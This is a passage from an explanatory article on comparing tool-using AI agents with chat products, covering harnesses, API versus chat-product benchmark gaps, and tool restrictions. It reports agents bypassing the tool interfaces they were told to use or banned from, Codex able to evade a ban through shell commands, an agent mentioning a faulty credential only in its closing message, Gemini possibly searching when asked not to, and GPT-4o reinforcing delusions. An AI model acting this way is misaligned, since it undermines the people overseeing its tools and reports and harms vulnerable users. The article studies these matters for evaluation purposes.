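# Comparing tool-using AI agents with general chat products: tools, sandboxes and reproducibility

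## What is being compared when an agent is tested against a chat product?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, using tools such as web search or a code runner. Companies and research groups build agents for particular jobs. To show how well an agent performs, they often give the same tasks to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and compare the scores. These chat products are convenient for comparison because readers know them and anyone with an account can run the test. But each product combines a model with its provider's own instructions, tools and settings, and a tester can see only some of these.

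In one question from GAIA, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for general AI assistants, the assistant must use an Excel file of a fast-food chain's sales by menu item to find the chain's total sales of food, excluding drinks. The benchmark's paper, *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), prints the response of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in a ChatGPT mode that could run code. GPT-4 wrote a few lines of Python to open the file and add up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, then gave the correct total, $89,706.00.

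GPT-4 is the *model*, the trained network that takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a spreadsheet by itself. *ChatGPT plugins*, a 2023 OpenAI post, explains that a language model on its own can only produce text, and that another process has to carry out any instructions the text contains. In the fast-food example, the text was Python code and the other process was a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment with its own software packages, time limits and network rules. Running code is one example of a *tool*, a function that the model can call. Developers who build on Claude define a tool by its name, description and input format. According to Anthropic, the model then produces a request to call the tool, and the developer's code runs it and returns the result. The software that handles these requests and results is the *harness* (many papers say "scaffold"). It assembles the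 text that goes to the model, runs the tools, handles errors and determines when the work stops.

Suppose a firm builds an agent specially for sales spreadsheets. Its developers reach a model through an *API*, the programming interface by which software sends requests to the model. Their harness might turn the workbook into a clean table before the model receives it, add a list of the menu items that count as drinks, and check the total against the till records. A user of a *chat product* drops the file into a window and types the question. The two systems have the same kinds of parts, but the firm chose its own and can write them down, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic or Google chose the chat product's parts and can change them at any time.

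### One message through a chat product

The API and the chat product are two *access routes* to a provider's models. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions by both routes and found that scores often differed. For this audit, they divided a request's path into layers, from the text box to the displayed answer. We can trace the fast-food question along the same path.

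The first difference is in the input. An API user controls the exact wording of the whole request, and can upload a file once and refer to it in later requests. In a chat product, the provider's software handles the upload before it reaches the model. OpenAI warns in *Data analysis with ChatGPT* that a file may upload successfully and still be too large, too complex or too poorly structured for complete analysis. A successful upload therefore does not prove that the answer is based on the whole workbook.

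The user's account can also affect which model receives the question, because providers may vary the model by subscription tier, gradual feature rollout and experimental group. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, users on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, while paying users get GPT-6 or GPT-6.2 as the rollouts reach them. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium level. A tester working through several hundred spreadsheets could therefore get the first answers from one model and the rest from another. API users name a model in each request, but nobody outside the provider can inspect what happens to the request after that.

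A chat product may also send the model context from the user's account alongside the question, including custom instructions, the conversation so far and, if the user has left memory on, facts from past chats. If an earlier test chat established that milkshakes count as drinks, that fact may help the model in a later one. Through the API, the developer specifies the messages that make up this context.

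The provider of a chat product also adds a *system prompt*, which is text that precedes the user's message and tells the model how to behave. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps place one at the start of every conversation, that Anthropic revises it periodically, and that the revisions do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which covers only some chats with web search turned off. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record that a system prompt update in January 2026 changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant. An API user starts without a system prompt and can write one.

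Sampling and reasoning settings control how a model generates text. *Temperature* sets how random the choice of each next word or word fragment is, and *top-p* limits that choice to the most likely candidates. Reasoning effort sets how much text the model may work through before and during its answer. Many models accept some of these settings through the API. ChatGPT users instead get a slider, with levels from Instant to Extra High depending on the plan, and OpenAI chooses the underlying values. OpenAI cautions that thinking time is not directly comparable across models and that it will keep adjusting the settings, so "High" in one test may not use the same amount of computation as "High" in another.

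Each system runs on a particular version of a model. A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. An *alias*, such as gpt-5.3-chat-latest, is a name that the provider can switch to a newer version. API users can request a snapshot where the provider offers one. ChatGPT's menu has an entry called "Latest", which moved to GPT-6.2 in November 2026 for users the rollout had reached. A model can also change while keeping the same numbered name. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, in both ChatGPT and the API, without renaming it. Providers generally do not reveal which version produced a given chat response, so Wang and colleagues could only pair each chat model with the closest API name they found in documentation and public announcements.

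An API request gives the model no tools to use while it works unless the developer adds them. The developer can often configure them too. For example, Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* notes that OpenAI's hosted sandbox has 1 gigabyte of memory by default and can have up to 64. A chat product may call its tools automatically, and users can't always switch them off. In the spring of 2026, Wang and colleagues could disable the tools in ChatGPT and Claude but found no way to disable web search in Gemini, so they began each question with a sentence asking the model not to search.

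The last difference is in how the answer is displayed. An API returns a raw response that a program can store and grade. A chat product adds formatting and citations, and may filter the text before showing it. With GPT-6, ChatGPT can mix text with visuals and interactive elements, and the setting that reduces them does not guarantee plain text. The tester then has to extract the sales total from the page. According to *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*, OpenAI's agreement for business customers prohibits automatic data extraction, so testers tend to copy answers by hand and run small tests.

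### What the chat products include in late 2026

Chat products now include many features besides chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview* lists web search, a deep research mode that reads many sources and writes a cited report, image analysis and generation, file and audio uploads, data analysis, memory, and scheduled tasks. Data analysis matters most for the fast-food question. ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data analysis tasks, in an environment that cannot make requests to the outside web, but OpenAI does not specify which ones. In July 2026, the company added ChatGPT Work, which Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) describes as an agent that handles longer, multi-step tasks, can use connected apps and files, and can create documents.

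Claude's apps offer a similar range. Anthropic's *Features and capabilities* articles cover web search, a research mode, file creation and editing, projects that retrieve passages from stored documents, and plugins. They also cover artifacts, which users can share or install as apps, and skills, which users can write themselves. The Stanford auditors found that Gemini includes web search when they tried to remove it.

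So a test of "an agent against ChatGPT" is in most cases a test of one agent against another that runs in OpenAI's harness. The name "ChatGPT" does not identify which agent was tested. Some models, such as GPT-6.1 Terra, are available in Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but not in ordinary chat. GPT-5.6 Terra is available to API developers but is not in the ordinary chat menu. A report that names only the product omits the mode, plan, model and thinking level, any of which could change the answer about the burgers.

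### The plugin baseline of 2023

The difficulty arose soon after ChatGPT gained tools. In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as Wolfram for computation or Expedia for travel. OpenAI also hosted two plugins itself, a web browser and a code interpreter. Users chose which outside plugins to enable, and the system put their documentation in the model's context so that the model could call them.

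Mialon and colleagues wanted to test the best assistant of the day on GAIA's 466 questions. GPT-4 with plugins had no API, unlike GPT-4 alone, so they typed the questions into ChatGPT by hand. Users had to choose between the code-running mode and up to three outside plugins, so the team chose for each question by guessing which abilities it would need. They often picked a link reader, a web browser and a calculation tool. Plugins changed or vanished from the store during the work, and OpenAI temporarily withdrew its own search tool because it could get around paywalls.

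The team called GPT-4's score with plugins, about 15% against 92% for people, an "oracle" estimate of what the model might do with stable plugins and automatic selection, and said that others could not easily reproduce it. They could give the exact code version for AutoGPT, an early open-source agent that ran on GPT-4 and chose its tools automatically, but had no equivalent for the plugins. In their discussion, they warned that models behind an API may change over time, which makes a past evaluation unrepeatable, and that chat plugins make the problem worse.

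"ChatGPT with plugins" refers to different systems in a 2023 paper and a 2026 paper. OpenAI stopped new conversations with the original plugins on 19 March 2024 and let existing ones run until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its community forum. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with a user's own instructions and files, replaced them. OpenAI is now phasing out custom GPTs too. Its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* give 26 October 2026 as the date affected business workspaces lost the ability to create them, and direct users to plugins. OpenAI had brought back the word "plugins" in March 2026, when it introduced them for Codex alone. In ChatGPT, a plugin is now a bundle that can hold written guidance, connections to outside apps, or both, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* states that ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they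 are relevant.

*MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists its purpose-built agent at 25.9% on GAIA's private questions, compared with an older score of 14.6% for GPT-4 with plugins. The lead is respectable, given that people had picked the plugins for GPT-4. But the last plugin conversations stopped working in April 2024, the month the paper appeared, so nobody can run GPT-4 with plugins again to check the result.

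### Which system, or which model?

Someone with forty sales workbooks to process wants to know which system does the job better, so everything around the model counts. If the purpose-built agent does better because its developers supplied a list of drinks, that advantage counts too, and removing the list for fairness would defeat the purpose of the test. The result applies to the two systems as they were on the day of the test, under the plan and settings the tester used. GAIA is likewise designed to judge an assistant as a whole, not to trace errors to the browser or the image reader.

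A researcher who tracks the progress of AI may instead want to know which model is more capable. That requires changing the model while keeping the rest of the system the same. In the *MMAC-Copilot* table, GPT-4 alone scores 4.0%, AutoGPT running on GPT-4 scores 5.0%, and GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins scores 14.6%. These scores can't be read as a ranking of models, because all three systems use GPT-4. The label may cover more than one version of GPT-4, so the differences aren't a clean measure of what tools add either. The later *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports GAIA results for each pair of harness and model. Its top score, 64.8%, is for Claude Opus 4 inside one named harness.

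A little algebra shows why a single comparison cannot serve both purposes. Write S(m, h) for the score of model m with surroundings h: the harness, tools, instructions and settings together. The purpose-built agent has model 1 and surroundings 1, the chat product has model 2 and surroundings 2, and the difference between their scores splits into two parts:

S(m₁, h₁) − S(m₂, h₂) = [S(m₁, h₁) − S(m₂, h₁)] + [S(m₂, h₁) − S(m₂, h₂)]

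The first bracket compares the two models inside the purpose-built agent. The second compares the two products' surroundings, with the chat product's model in both. A head-to-head test measures only the sum of these differences. If the agent gets 80% of the workbooks right and the chat product gets 70%, the same ten-point lead could arise in different ways. If the chat product's model would score 85% in the agent's surroundings, the agent's model is five points worse for this job and its surroundings are fifteen points better. If the chat product's model would score 65% there, the agent's model is fifteen points better and its surroundings are five points worse.

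Dividing the lead between the model and its surroundings requires the missing score, S(m₂, h₁), which a tester can obtain only if the chat product's model is also available through the API. Even then, the score is only as close as the match between the model names in the API and the chat product. If the agent and the chat product already run on the same model, the first bracket is zero and the whole lead comes from the surroundings. The lead could also be divided using a score for the agent's model in the chat product's surroundings, which might give different figures because a harness can suit one model better than another. Outsiders cannot run that test because they cannot put a model of their own choosing inside ChatGPT.

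## Does a model score the same through its chat product as through its API?

The firm with the spreadsheet agent might compare it with ChatGPT by sending questions to OpenAI's API, because a program can do that overnight. The API score can stand in for ChatGPT's only if the model does about equally well by both routes, and often it does not. When Wang and colleagues at Stanford audited seven systems on nine benchmarks, API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than chat product scores. The difference for a single system on a single benchmark ranged from 3 points in the chat product's favour to 28 points in the API's, so the firm can't get a ChatGPT score by subtracting 3.4 from an API score.

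### Sending the same question by both routes

The seven systems were GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash at its Fast and Thinking settings. Between March and May 2026, the team asked every system each question five times through the chat product and five times through the API. Six of the benchmarks come from a public leaderboard and contain 28,659 questions in total, too many to enter into a website, so the team used an existing subset of the 858 most informative. It added samples from three other benchmarks, on social bias, specialist knowledge and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

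Most of the team's work went into making the two routes comparable. Its software opened a chat window and prepared an API request for each system, waited until all were ready, and then submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one of the two tests. The accounts were new, with memory and chat history off, and all accounts with the same provider had the same subscription. The software typed each question instead of pasting it, because one website turned long pasted text into an attached file. It then stripped the formatting from the chat answers, and the same grading program marked both sets. A team member checked 1,280 grades by hand, mostly for answers marked wrong, and agreed with 98.7% of them.

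A plain average of the results would treat five attempts at one question as five separate pieces of evidence. The auditors instead fitted a *mixed-effects model*, a regression that allows for repeated attempts and for differences in difficulty. For one attempt at one question, it reads:

y = β₀ + β₁x + γ₀ⱼ + γ₁ⱼx + uₖ + vₗ + ε

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and x is 1 for the API and 0 for the chat product. The average chat score is β₀. The term γ₀ⱼ adjusts it for how hard benchmark j is, uₖ for how strong system k is, and vₗ for how hard question l is. The auditors wanted to estimate β₁, the average gain from using the API. The term γ₁ⱼ lets that gain vary by benchmark, and ε is the remaining variation.

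The estimate of β₁ was 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. The interval is wide because there were only nine benchmarks and the gap varied considerably among them. The auditors also ran a *bootstrap*, which recalculates the result thousands of times on random redraws of the questions. It gave 3.2 points, with an interval from 2.8 to 3.6. The bootstrap keeps the nine benchmarks and seven systems fixed, so its narrower interval applies only to them. The wider interval is the appropriate one for a tenth benchmark of the same kind.

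### Where the gap was large

| Benchmark | What it asks | API, % | Chat product, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the sensible ending to a passage | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many academic subjects | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.5 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 98.7 | 97.0 | 1.7 |
| BBQ | Questions that invite a social stereotype | 93.3 | 91.1 | 2.2 |
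| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common misconception | 92.0 | 89.1 | 2.9 |
| AA-Omniscience | Specialist facts, in free text | 49.9 | 46.0 | 3.9 |
| WinoGrande | Fill a blank with one of two candidates | 93.8 | 88.5 | 5.3 |
| AITA | Judge a personal dispute told from each side | 79.1 | 67.2 | 11.9 |

*Average scores of the seven systems in the audit by Wang and colleagues.*

The largest gap is on AITA, which takes its name and stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each story comes in two versions, one told by the person in the right and one by the person in the wrong. A model loses the point if it sides with the storyteller both times. Claude Haiku avoided this in 72.6% of pairs through the API and 44.2% in Claude's app, the 28-point difference mentioned above. That difference matters to anyone who asks a chatbot for advice, but it is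 weak evidence of whether the model can do a job. Without AITA, the average gap falls to about 2.3 points.

Chat product and API scores differed in 42 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, a count that includes only differences that were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The API scored higher in 40 of the 42. ChatGPT scored higher than its API in the other two, which were GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag and on BBQ.

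GPT 5.4 Thinking's result on WinoGrande stands out, at 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. The gap also varied far more among the five runs than it did for any other system on that benchmark, which suggests that something in the chat product differed from run to run. The cause is unknown, but it can't have been a gradual update, because the team collected these answers on a single day in March, three days after the date on the API snapshot.

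### Asking the same question again

Scores also depend on how consistent a system is. *Test-retest agreement* is the chance that two runs of the same system on the same question are both right or both wrong. Five runs make ten pairs. If a system gets a question right four times and wrong once, six of the ten pairs agree, so its agreement is 60%. With three right and two wrong, it is 40%. High agreement doesn't imply accuracy, since a system that gets the question wrong all five times has 100% agreement.

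Across all the questions, agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat products, a difference of 2.1 points (95% interval 1.8 to 2.4). Most of the difference comes from ChatGPT, where agreement was lower than through the API by 5.6 points for GPT 5.4 Thinking and 3.9 points for GPT 5.3 Instant. For the Claude and Gemini systems, the difference was between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

On a 200-question test, 94.8% agreement means about ten answers will switch between right and wrong if the test is rerun through the chat product, compared with about six through the API. Some answers will switch from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the total score will change by less than that. But a report that discusses individual failures ("ChatGPT could not do question 14") may well describe a question the same product would get right on the next attempt.

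### Rankings and reversals

People often use benchmarks to rank systems, so the auditors also compared the seven systems' rankings through the chat products and through the APIs. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The mean correlation over the nine benchmarks was 0.52.

The correlations behind that average differed widely between benchmarks. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. It was only 0.07 on GSM8K, where all seven API scores fell between 97.9% and 99.1%, a spread of about three questions out of 237. With a spread that small, the ranking could easily change if the test were repeated through the same route. The low correlations therefore reflect near-ties between systems as much as an effect of the access route.

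The same caution applies to the two reversals the paper highlights. On BBQ, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost by 90.8% to 93.9% in ChatGPT. A buyer who relied on the API scores would have picked the model that scored lower in ChatGPT, though the difference there is only about six questions out of 200. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet led Haiku by 92.4% to 87.3% through the API but trailed by 88.3% to 89.0% in the app. The app difference is one question out of 133, so the two were effectively tied there.

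### Is the gap as large as a new model version?

Wang and colleagues say that switching from the API to the chat product can hurt performance as much as "downgrading a full model version". To measure a version change, they ran GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 with its reasoning turned off, both through the API. Scores on the nine benchmarks differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring which model scored higher. The gap between the API and ChatGPT for GPT 5.4 Thinking averaged 5.0 points.

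The second figure depends heavily on the odd WinoGrande result. Without that benchmark, the average gap for GPT 5.4 Thinking is 3.3 points and the average version difference is 4.0. Excluding AITA as well makes both 2.5. The two are therefore of similar size for this one system, and the gap is larger only when WinoGrande is included. GPT 5.4 Thinking also had the largest gap of the seven systems in the main analysis, at 4.6 points, while Gemini 3 Flash Thinking had the smallest, at 1.9.

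With reasoning off, the newer GPT 5.4 scored below GPT 5.3 Instant on eight of the nine benchmarks and above it only on AITA, so "downgrading" is the wrong word. The audit supports the narrower claim that switching between the chat product and the API can change a score by about as much as switching between two neighbouring versions. That is enough to make a comparison between an agent and a chat product unreliable when the agent leads by three or four points.

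### Can API settings reproduce the chat product?

If the system prompt or the sampling settings caused the gap, a tester could copy them through the API and get the chat product's results with the API's convenience. The auditors tried copying both.

The system prompts added before each API question were texts that other people had published as the hidden instructions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They covered five of the seven systems. With these prompts, test-retest agreement through the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the chat products' 94.8%. The instructions therefore seem to account for much of the chat products' lower test-retest agreement.

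Accuracy is a different matter, as three of the 45 combinations show:

| System and benchmark | API alone, % | API with copied prompt, % | Chat product, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |

In the first row, the copied prompt gives almost exactly the chat score. In the other two, it moves the API score the wrong way, by 25 points on HellaSwag. Averaged over all 45 gaps with their signs, the API's lead falls from 3.4 points to 0.5 with the copied prompt, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that average. If we ignore the signs, the gaps in the results table average 3.8 points without the prompt and 4.2 with it. (The figures in the paper's text are 6.5 and 6.4, and the change is described there as insignificant.) With either set of figures, the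 copied prompt did not make the API score a better predictor of the chat score on a particular benchmark.

This shows that a tester can't fix the problem by pasting in a leaked prompt. System prompts may still matter, since the published texts may be incomplete or out of date, and the auditors call the experiment a diagnostic rather than a reconstruction.

The auditors then varied the settings, one at a time, for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. Varying temperature across three values and top-p across two made no significant difference to accuracy, and the largest spread for any model was 1.6 points. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in one of eight cases, GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points.

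Turning reasoning on at all had larger effects than these, but it did not consistently bring scores closer to the chat product's. On BBQ, it raised Claude Haiku's score from about 88% to about 92%, further from the 84.0% the model scored in Claude's app. On HellaSwag, it lowered the score from about 92% to 88%, closer to the app's 89.2%. The experiment left out WinoGrande and AITA, where the gaps were largest, so settings could matter more there.

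### What the audit could not see

The auditors' central caveat is that they could match models only by name, so some of the gap could come from differences between the models themselves. The audit measures how well the API *as documented* predicts the chat product, which is what a tester needs to know, but it doesn't isolate the chat product's effect on a given model.

Some simpler explanations look unlikely. On BBQ, three accounts with the same provider got similar scores, although one ChatGPT account scored about 3 points below the other two. Time of day and day of the week explained almost nothing. The paper is inconsistent about whether each question had a new chat, but a check on BBQ suggests this mattered little. With a new chat for each question, Claude Haiku scored 83.1% instead of 84.0%, and GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.7% instead of 93.9%.

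A bigger limit for our purposes is that the audit switched off most of the features that make a chat product an agent. Only Gemini may still have searched the web at times, despite the request not to. The questions were short texts without files. On a question like the fast-food one, ChatGPT with its code runner could well beat a bare API call. The 3.4-point difference was measured without the products' main advantages, so its size and even its direction could change with the tools on.

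Personalisation was also off, but an earlier study by a different Wang and two of the same co-authors left it on. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and send back the answers. They put the same prompts to the corresponding models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API. Answers from real accounts varied much more than the API answers. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the API answers and 35% of the answers from real accounts. On one medical exam question, real accounts produced all four possible answers.

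The study doesn't show how much accuracy changes in real accounts. Only four of its prompts were benchmark questions with a right answer, and the researchers picked those four because the API answers to them already varied. Users' histories may not explain all of the extra variety, because the accounts also had hidden system prompts and settings, and the later audit found differences with personalisation switched off.

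Angelina Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate personal accounts through the API by giving the model context about an invented user. They put a stranger's past conversation before the question, retrieved the parts of past conversations most relevant to the question, or supplied a short profile of the user. On the recommendation prompts, the profiles tended to produce even more variety than real accounts did, and the other two methods produced less.

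They then ran 514 MMLU questions for ten simulated users with past conversations and ten with profiles. Scores varied more among these users than among ten plain repeats through the API. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user scored lower than any of the plain runs. The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard. However, the conversations were chosen at random, while a real memory feature would try to choose relevant facts, so the drop may be due more to irrelevant context than to memory. Testers still have a reason to use a clean account and report that they did.

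### Differences in behaviour

Several studies have compared the content of a model's replies through its chat product and its API, rather than their accuracy. The results matter for agent comparisons because a benchmark usually counts a refusal, or a reply that changes the subject, as a failure.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, Princeton, 2026) compared replies from ChatGPT with replies from the API. The team ran each of 14 opening messages with GPT-4o and GPT-5 both ways, which gave 56 conversations of twenty turns each. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user drifting into mania, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Research assistants marked every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting professional help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The scores below are averages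 per turn, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model and route | Harmful behaviours | Helpful behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than through the chat product. GPT-5 behaved worse through the chat product, but the evidence for that is weak. The difference in harmful behaviours is well within the margin of error, and the difference in helpful ones is larger but still uncertain with 14 conversations in each group. The two human graders agreed only moderately on individual turns (a correlation of 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals), although the overall pattern was the same whichever grader's scores the team used.

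These API models should have been close matches. OpenAI offered both under "chat-latest" aliases, and its documentation says the GPT-5 alias points to the snapshot used in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues list other possible differences, including system prompts, safety filters and routing. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and the team saw no sign that the API did the same. If this happened during the tests, some ChatGPT replies labeled GPT-4o came from a better-behaved model, which would fit the results.

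Long conversations also complicate the comparison, because an early difference can affect every later turn. The opening message was the same through the chat product and the API, but the simulated user then responded to whatever the model said, so differences could grow. For GPT-4o, the difference shrank. The API version began with far more escalation and reinforcement of delusions than the chat version, but the two were alike after about turn 15. Someone running a five-turn test would therefore have reached a different conclusion about how much the route matters than someone running a twenty-turn test. The test date might also change the result, since the GPT-5 alias behaved very differently two months earlier.

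Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent 30 questions about suicide to five systems, 100 times through the API and 100 times through the chat product. The models gave a direct answer 77.4% of the time through the API and 62.2% in the chat products. The gap was widest for the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer directly, with 24.8% answered directly through the API and 4.6% in the chat products. Gemini was an exception, giving direct answers slightly more often in its chat product (76.7%) than through the API (71.0%).

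Most of these chat products were more cautious than the models behind them, and their providers presumably intended this for such questions. The same caution would lower their scores on a benchmark in a field such as toxicology or emergency medicine. A purpose-built agent that reaches its model through the API could outscore the chat product because it declines fewer questions, even without a better model or better tools. A tester can check for this by counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

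Models do not always appear more restrained in their chat products. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) reports that when seven models filled in psychological questionnaires in Russian, their answers showed less hostility through the API, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. But the comparison was poorly controlled. The chat answers came from the personal accounts of 15 volunteers, who had used their chosen products for more than six months, in apps with memory. The instructions also differed. Through the API, the model was told to give the first answer that came to mind, while in the chat products it was told to give an accurate answer that matched its "state". Any of these differences could have produced the gap in hostility.

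Reports from the early years of ChatGPT also favoured the chat product. *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance* (Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2024) reported, without testing it, that developers generally found the web version better than the API, even with the same model. The paper gave four possible reasons: OpenAI updated the web version more often, it had a default system prompt, it kept the conversation history, and it might use a different temperature. The Stanford audit later tested the system prompt and the temperature, and neither explained the gap it found in 2026. The audit also kept past chats out of the test, so conversation history could not have caused the gap. The remaining reason, more frequent updates, would mean that the models themselves differ, which outsiders still cannot check.

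## Which tools did each system have, and which did it use?

The Stanford auditors could not switch off web search in Gemini, so they asked it not to search. That leaves three facts to report: Gemini had a search tool, it was not allowed to use it, and nobody knows how often it did so anyway. Papers often use a single phrase for all three, such as "with tools" or "without tools".

A tool is *offered* if the harness describes it to the model, and *permitted* if the test allows the model to use it. A tester can enforce a ban by cutting off access, or just state it in the prompt. The model *calls* a tool when it sends a request to use it. On the fast-food question, an agent might be offered a code runner and a search tool but told not to search. If it then adds up the columns without running any code, a wrong total isn't evidence against the code runner.

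### Agents that used a different tool

In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) set out to compare the cost of two ways of connecting a coding agent to GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. One was the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside services. A service that supports MCP runs a server that publishes a list of tools with their descriptions. Any harness that supports MCP can show this list to a model and pass the model's requests to the server, so developers don't need to write a new connection for every service. GitHub's server publishes 44 tools, including one that opens a pull request (a proposal to change shared code).

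The other way was the command line, where the agent sends commands to a *shell*, a program that runs them. The harness provides the shell as a single tool, and the model must have learned in training that a command beginning "gh pr create" opens a pull request.

In a first experiment, the team attached the MCP server in 21 runs, confirmed that it was connected in each one, and checked which tools the agents called.

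| What the agent called | Runs |
|---|---|
| MCP tools only | 6 |
| Shell commands only | 6 |
| Both | 6 |
| No tools | 3 |

The paper also lists four runs in which the agent bypassed both interfaces and queried GitHub's web API. The groups in the table already add up to 21, so these four presumably overlap with them. Either way, fewer than a third of the runs used the MCP tools alone. Explicitly telling the agent which interface to use made no material difference.

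For the main experiment, the team changed the configuration. In the MCP runs, the server had a GitHub credential but the agent's shell did not, so any attempt to reach GitHub through the shell's GitHub program failed. The command-line runs had no MCP server. This setup worked better than an instruction, which leaves the other route open. All 25 command-line runs with a record of tool calls used only the command line. Of the 17 MCP runs with a record, 11 used only MCP tools, four also used other tools, and two never called an MCP tool, so removing the shell's credential did not guarantee that the agent would use MCP.

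A tool may also be available but not work. Alier Forment and colleagues entered the MCP server's credential in a form that one harness did not recognise, so GitHub refused every call. The agent still received the full list of tools, called some of them, and completed part of the task at an ordinary cost. It mentioned the faulty setting only in its closing message. When this run was counted as a failure, more than 40% of the money spent on MCP runs went to failed attempts. After the team fixed the credential and repeated the run, the figure was 12.9%. A tester who checks only which tools were called, and not the results of the calls, would miss a fault like this one.

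### Switching a tool off or asking the model not to use it

Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, ran Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with three sets of tools: the default set, a shell plus tools for reading and searching files, and a single tool that runs Python and shell code. They removed Claude Code's editing tools completely, using a launch setting that disables individual tools. Codex has no such setting for its file-editing tool, so they restricted its use with an instruction at the start of the prompt.

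Codex mostly followed the instruction about which tool to use. In 110 log files, the editing tool appeared 344 times with the default tools, 7 times when Codex was supposed to use the shell and 4 times when it was supposed to use the code tool. The instruction worked much better here than in the GitHub experiment, which the researchers could know only by checking the logs.

They also point out a gap in their check. The log records a call to the editing tool as a file change, but if Codex rewrites the same lines with a shell command, the log records a shell command. Codex can therefore do what the ban was meant to prevent without using the banned tool. The direct queries to GitHub's web API raise the same problem, since shell commands can also fetch web pages. A useful log therefore keeps the full text of each command and its output.

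The restrictions barely changed how many tasks the agents completed. Yang and colleagues tested the agents on 93 computing tasks and 100 bug fixes, running each three times. Pass rates with the single code tool were within 2.5 percentage points of those with the cheaper of the other two tool sets, with no significant difference for either agent on either kind of task. Costs varied more, from 25% lower with the code tool to 14% higher, though the increase was not significant. Removing Claude Code's editing tool hardly changes its score because it can still edit files by running a script.

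Removing a tool matters far more when the agent has no substitute for it. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 300 tasks on 20 imitation web services, including music and video sites. It gives agents one tool that transcribes audio and another that extracts still images from video. When the 79 tasks on the music and video sites were rerun without either tool, the success rate of Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code fell from 57.0% to 26.6%. On the 43 of those tasks that an agent could not solve from titles, thumbnails or other page data, it fell from 48.8% to 14.0%. The model and the harness were the same in both tests, but a reader who saw only the two scores might think they came from different models. Kerboua and colleagues warn that differences between their combinations of model, harness and tools cannot generally be attributed to the model or the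 harness alone.

### The same abilities in a different form

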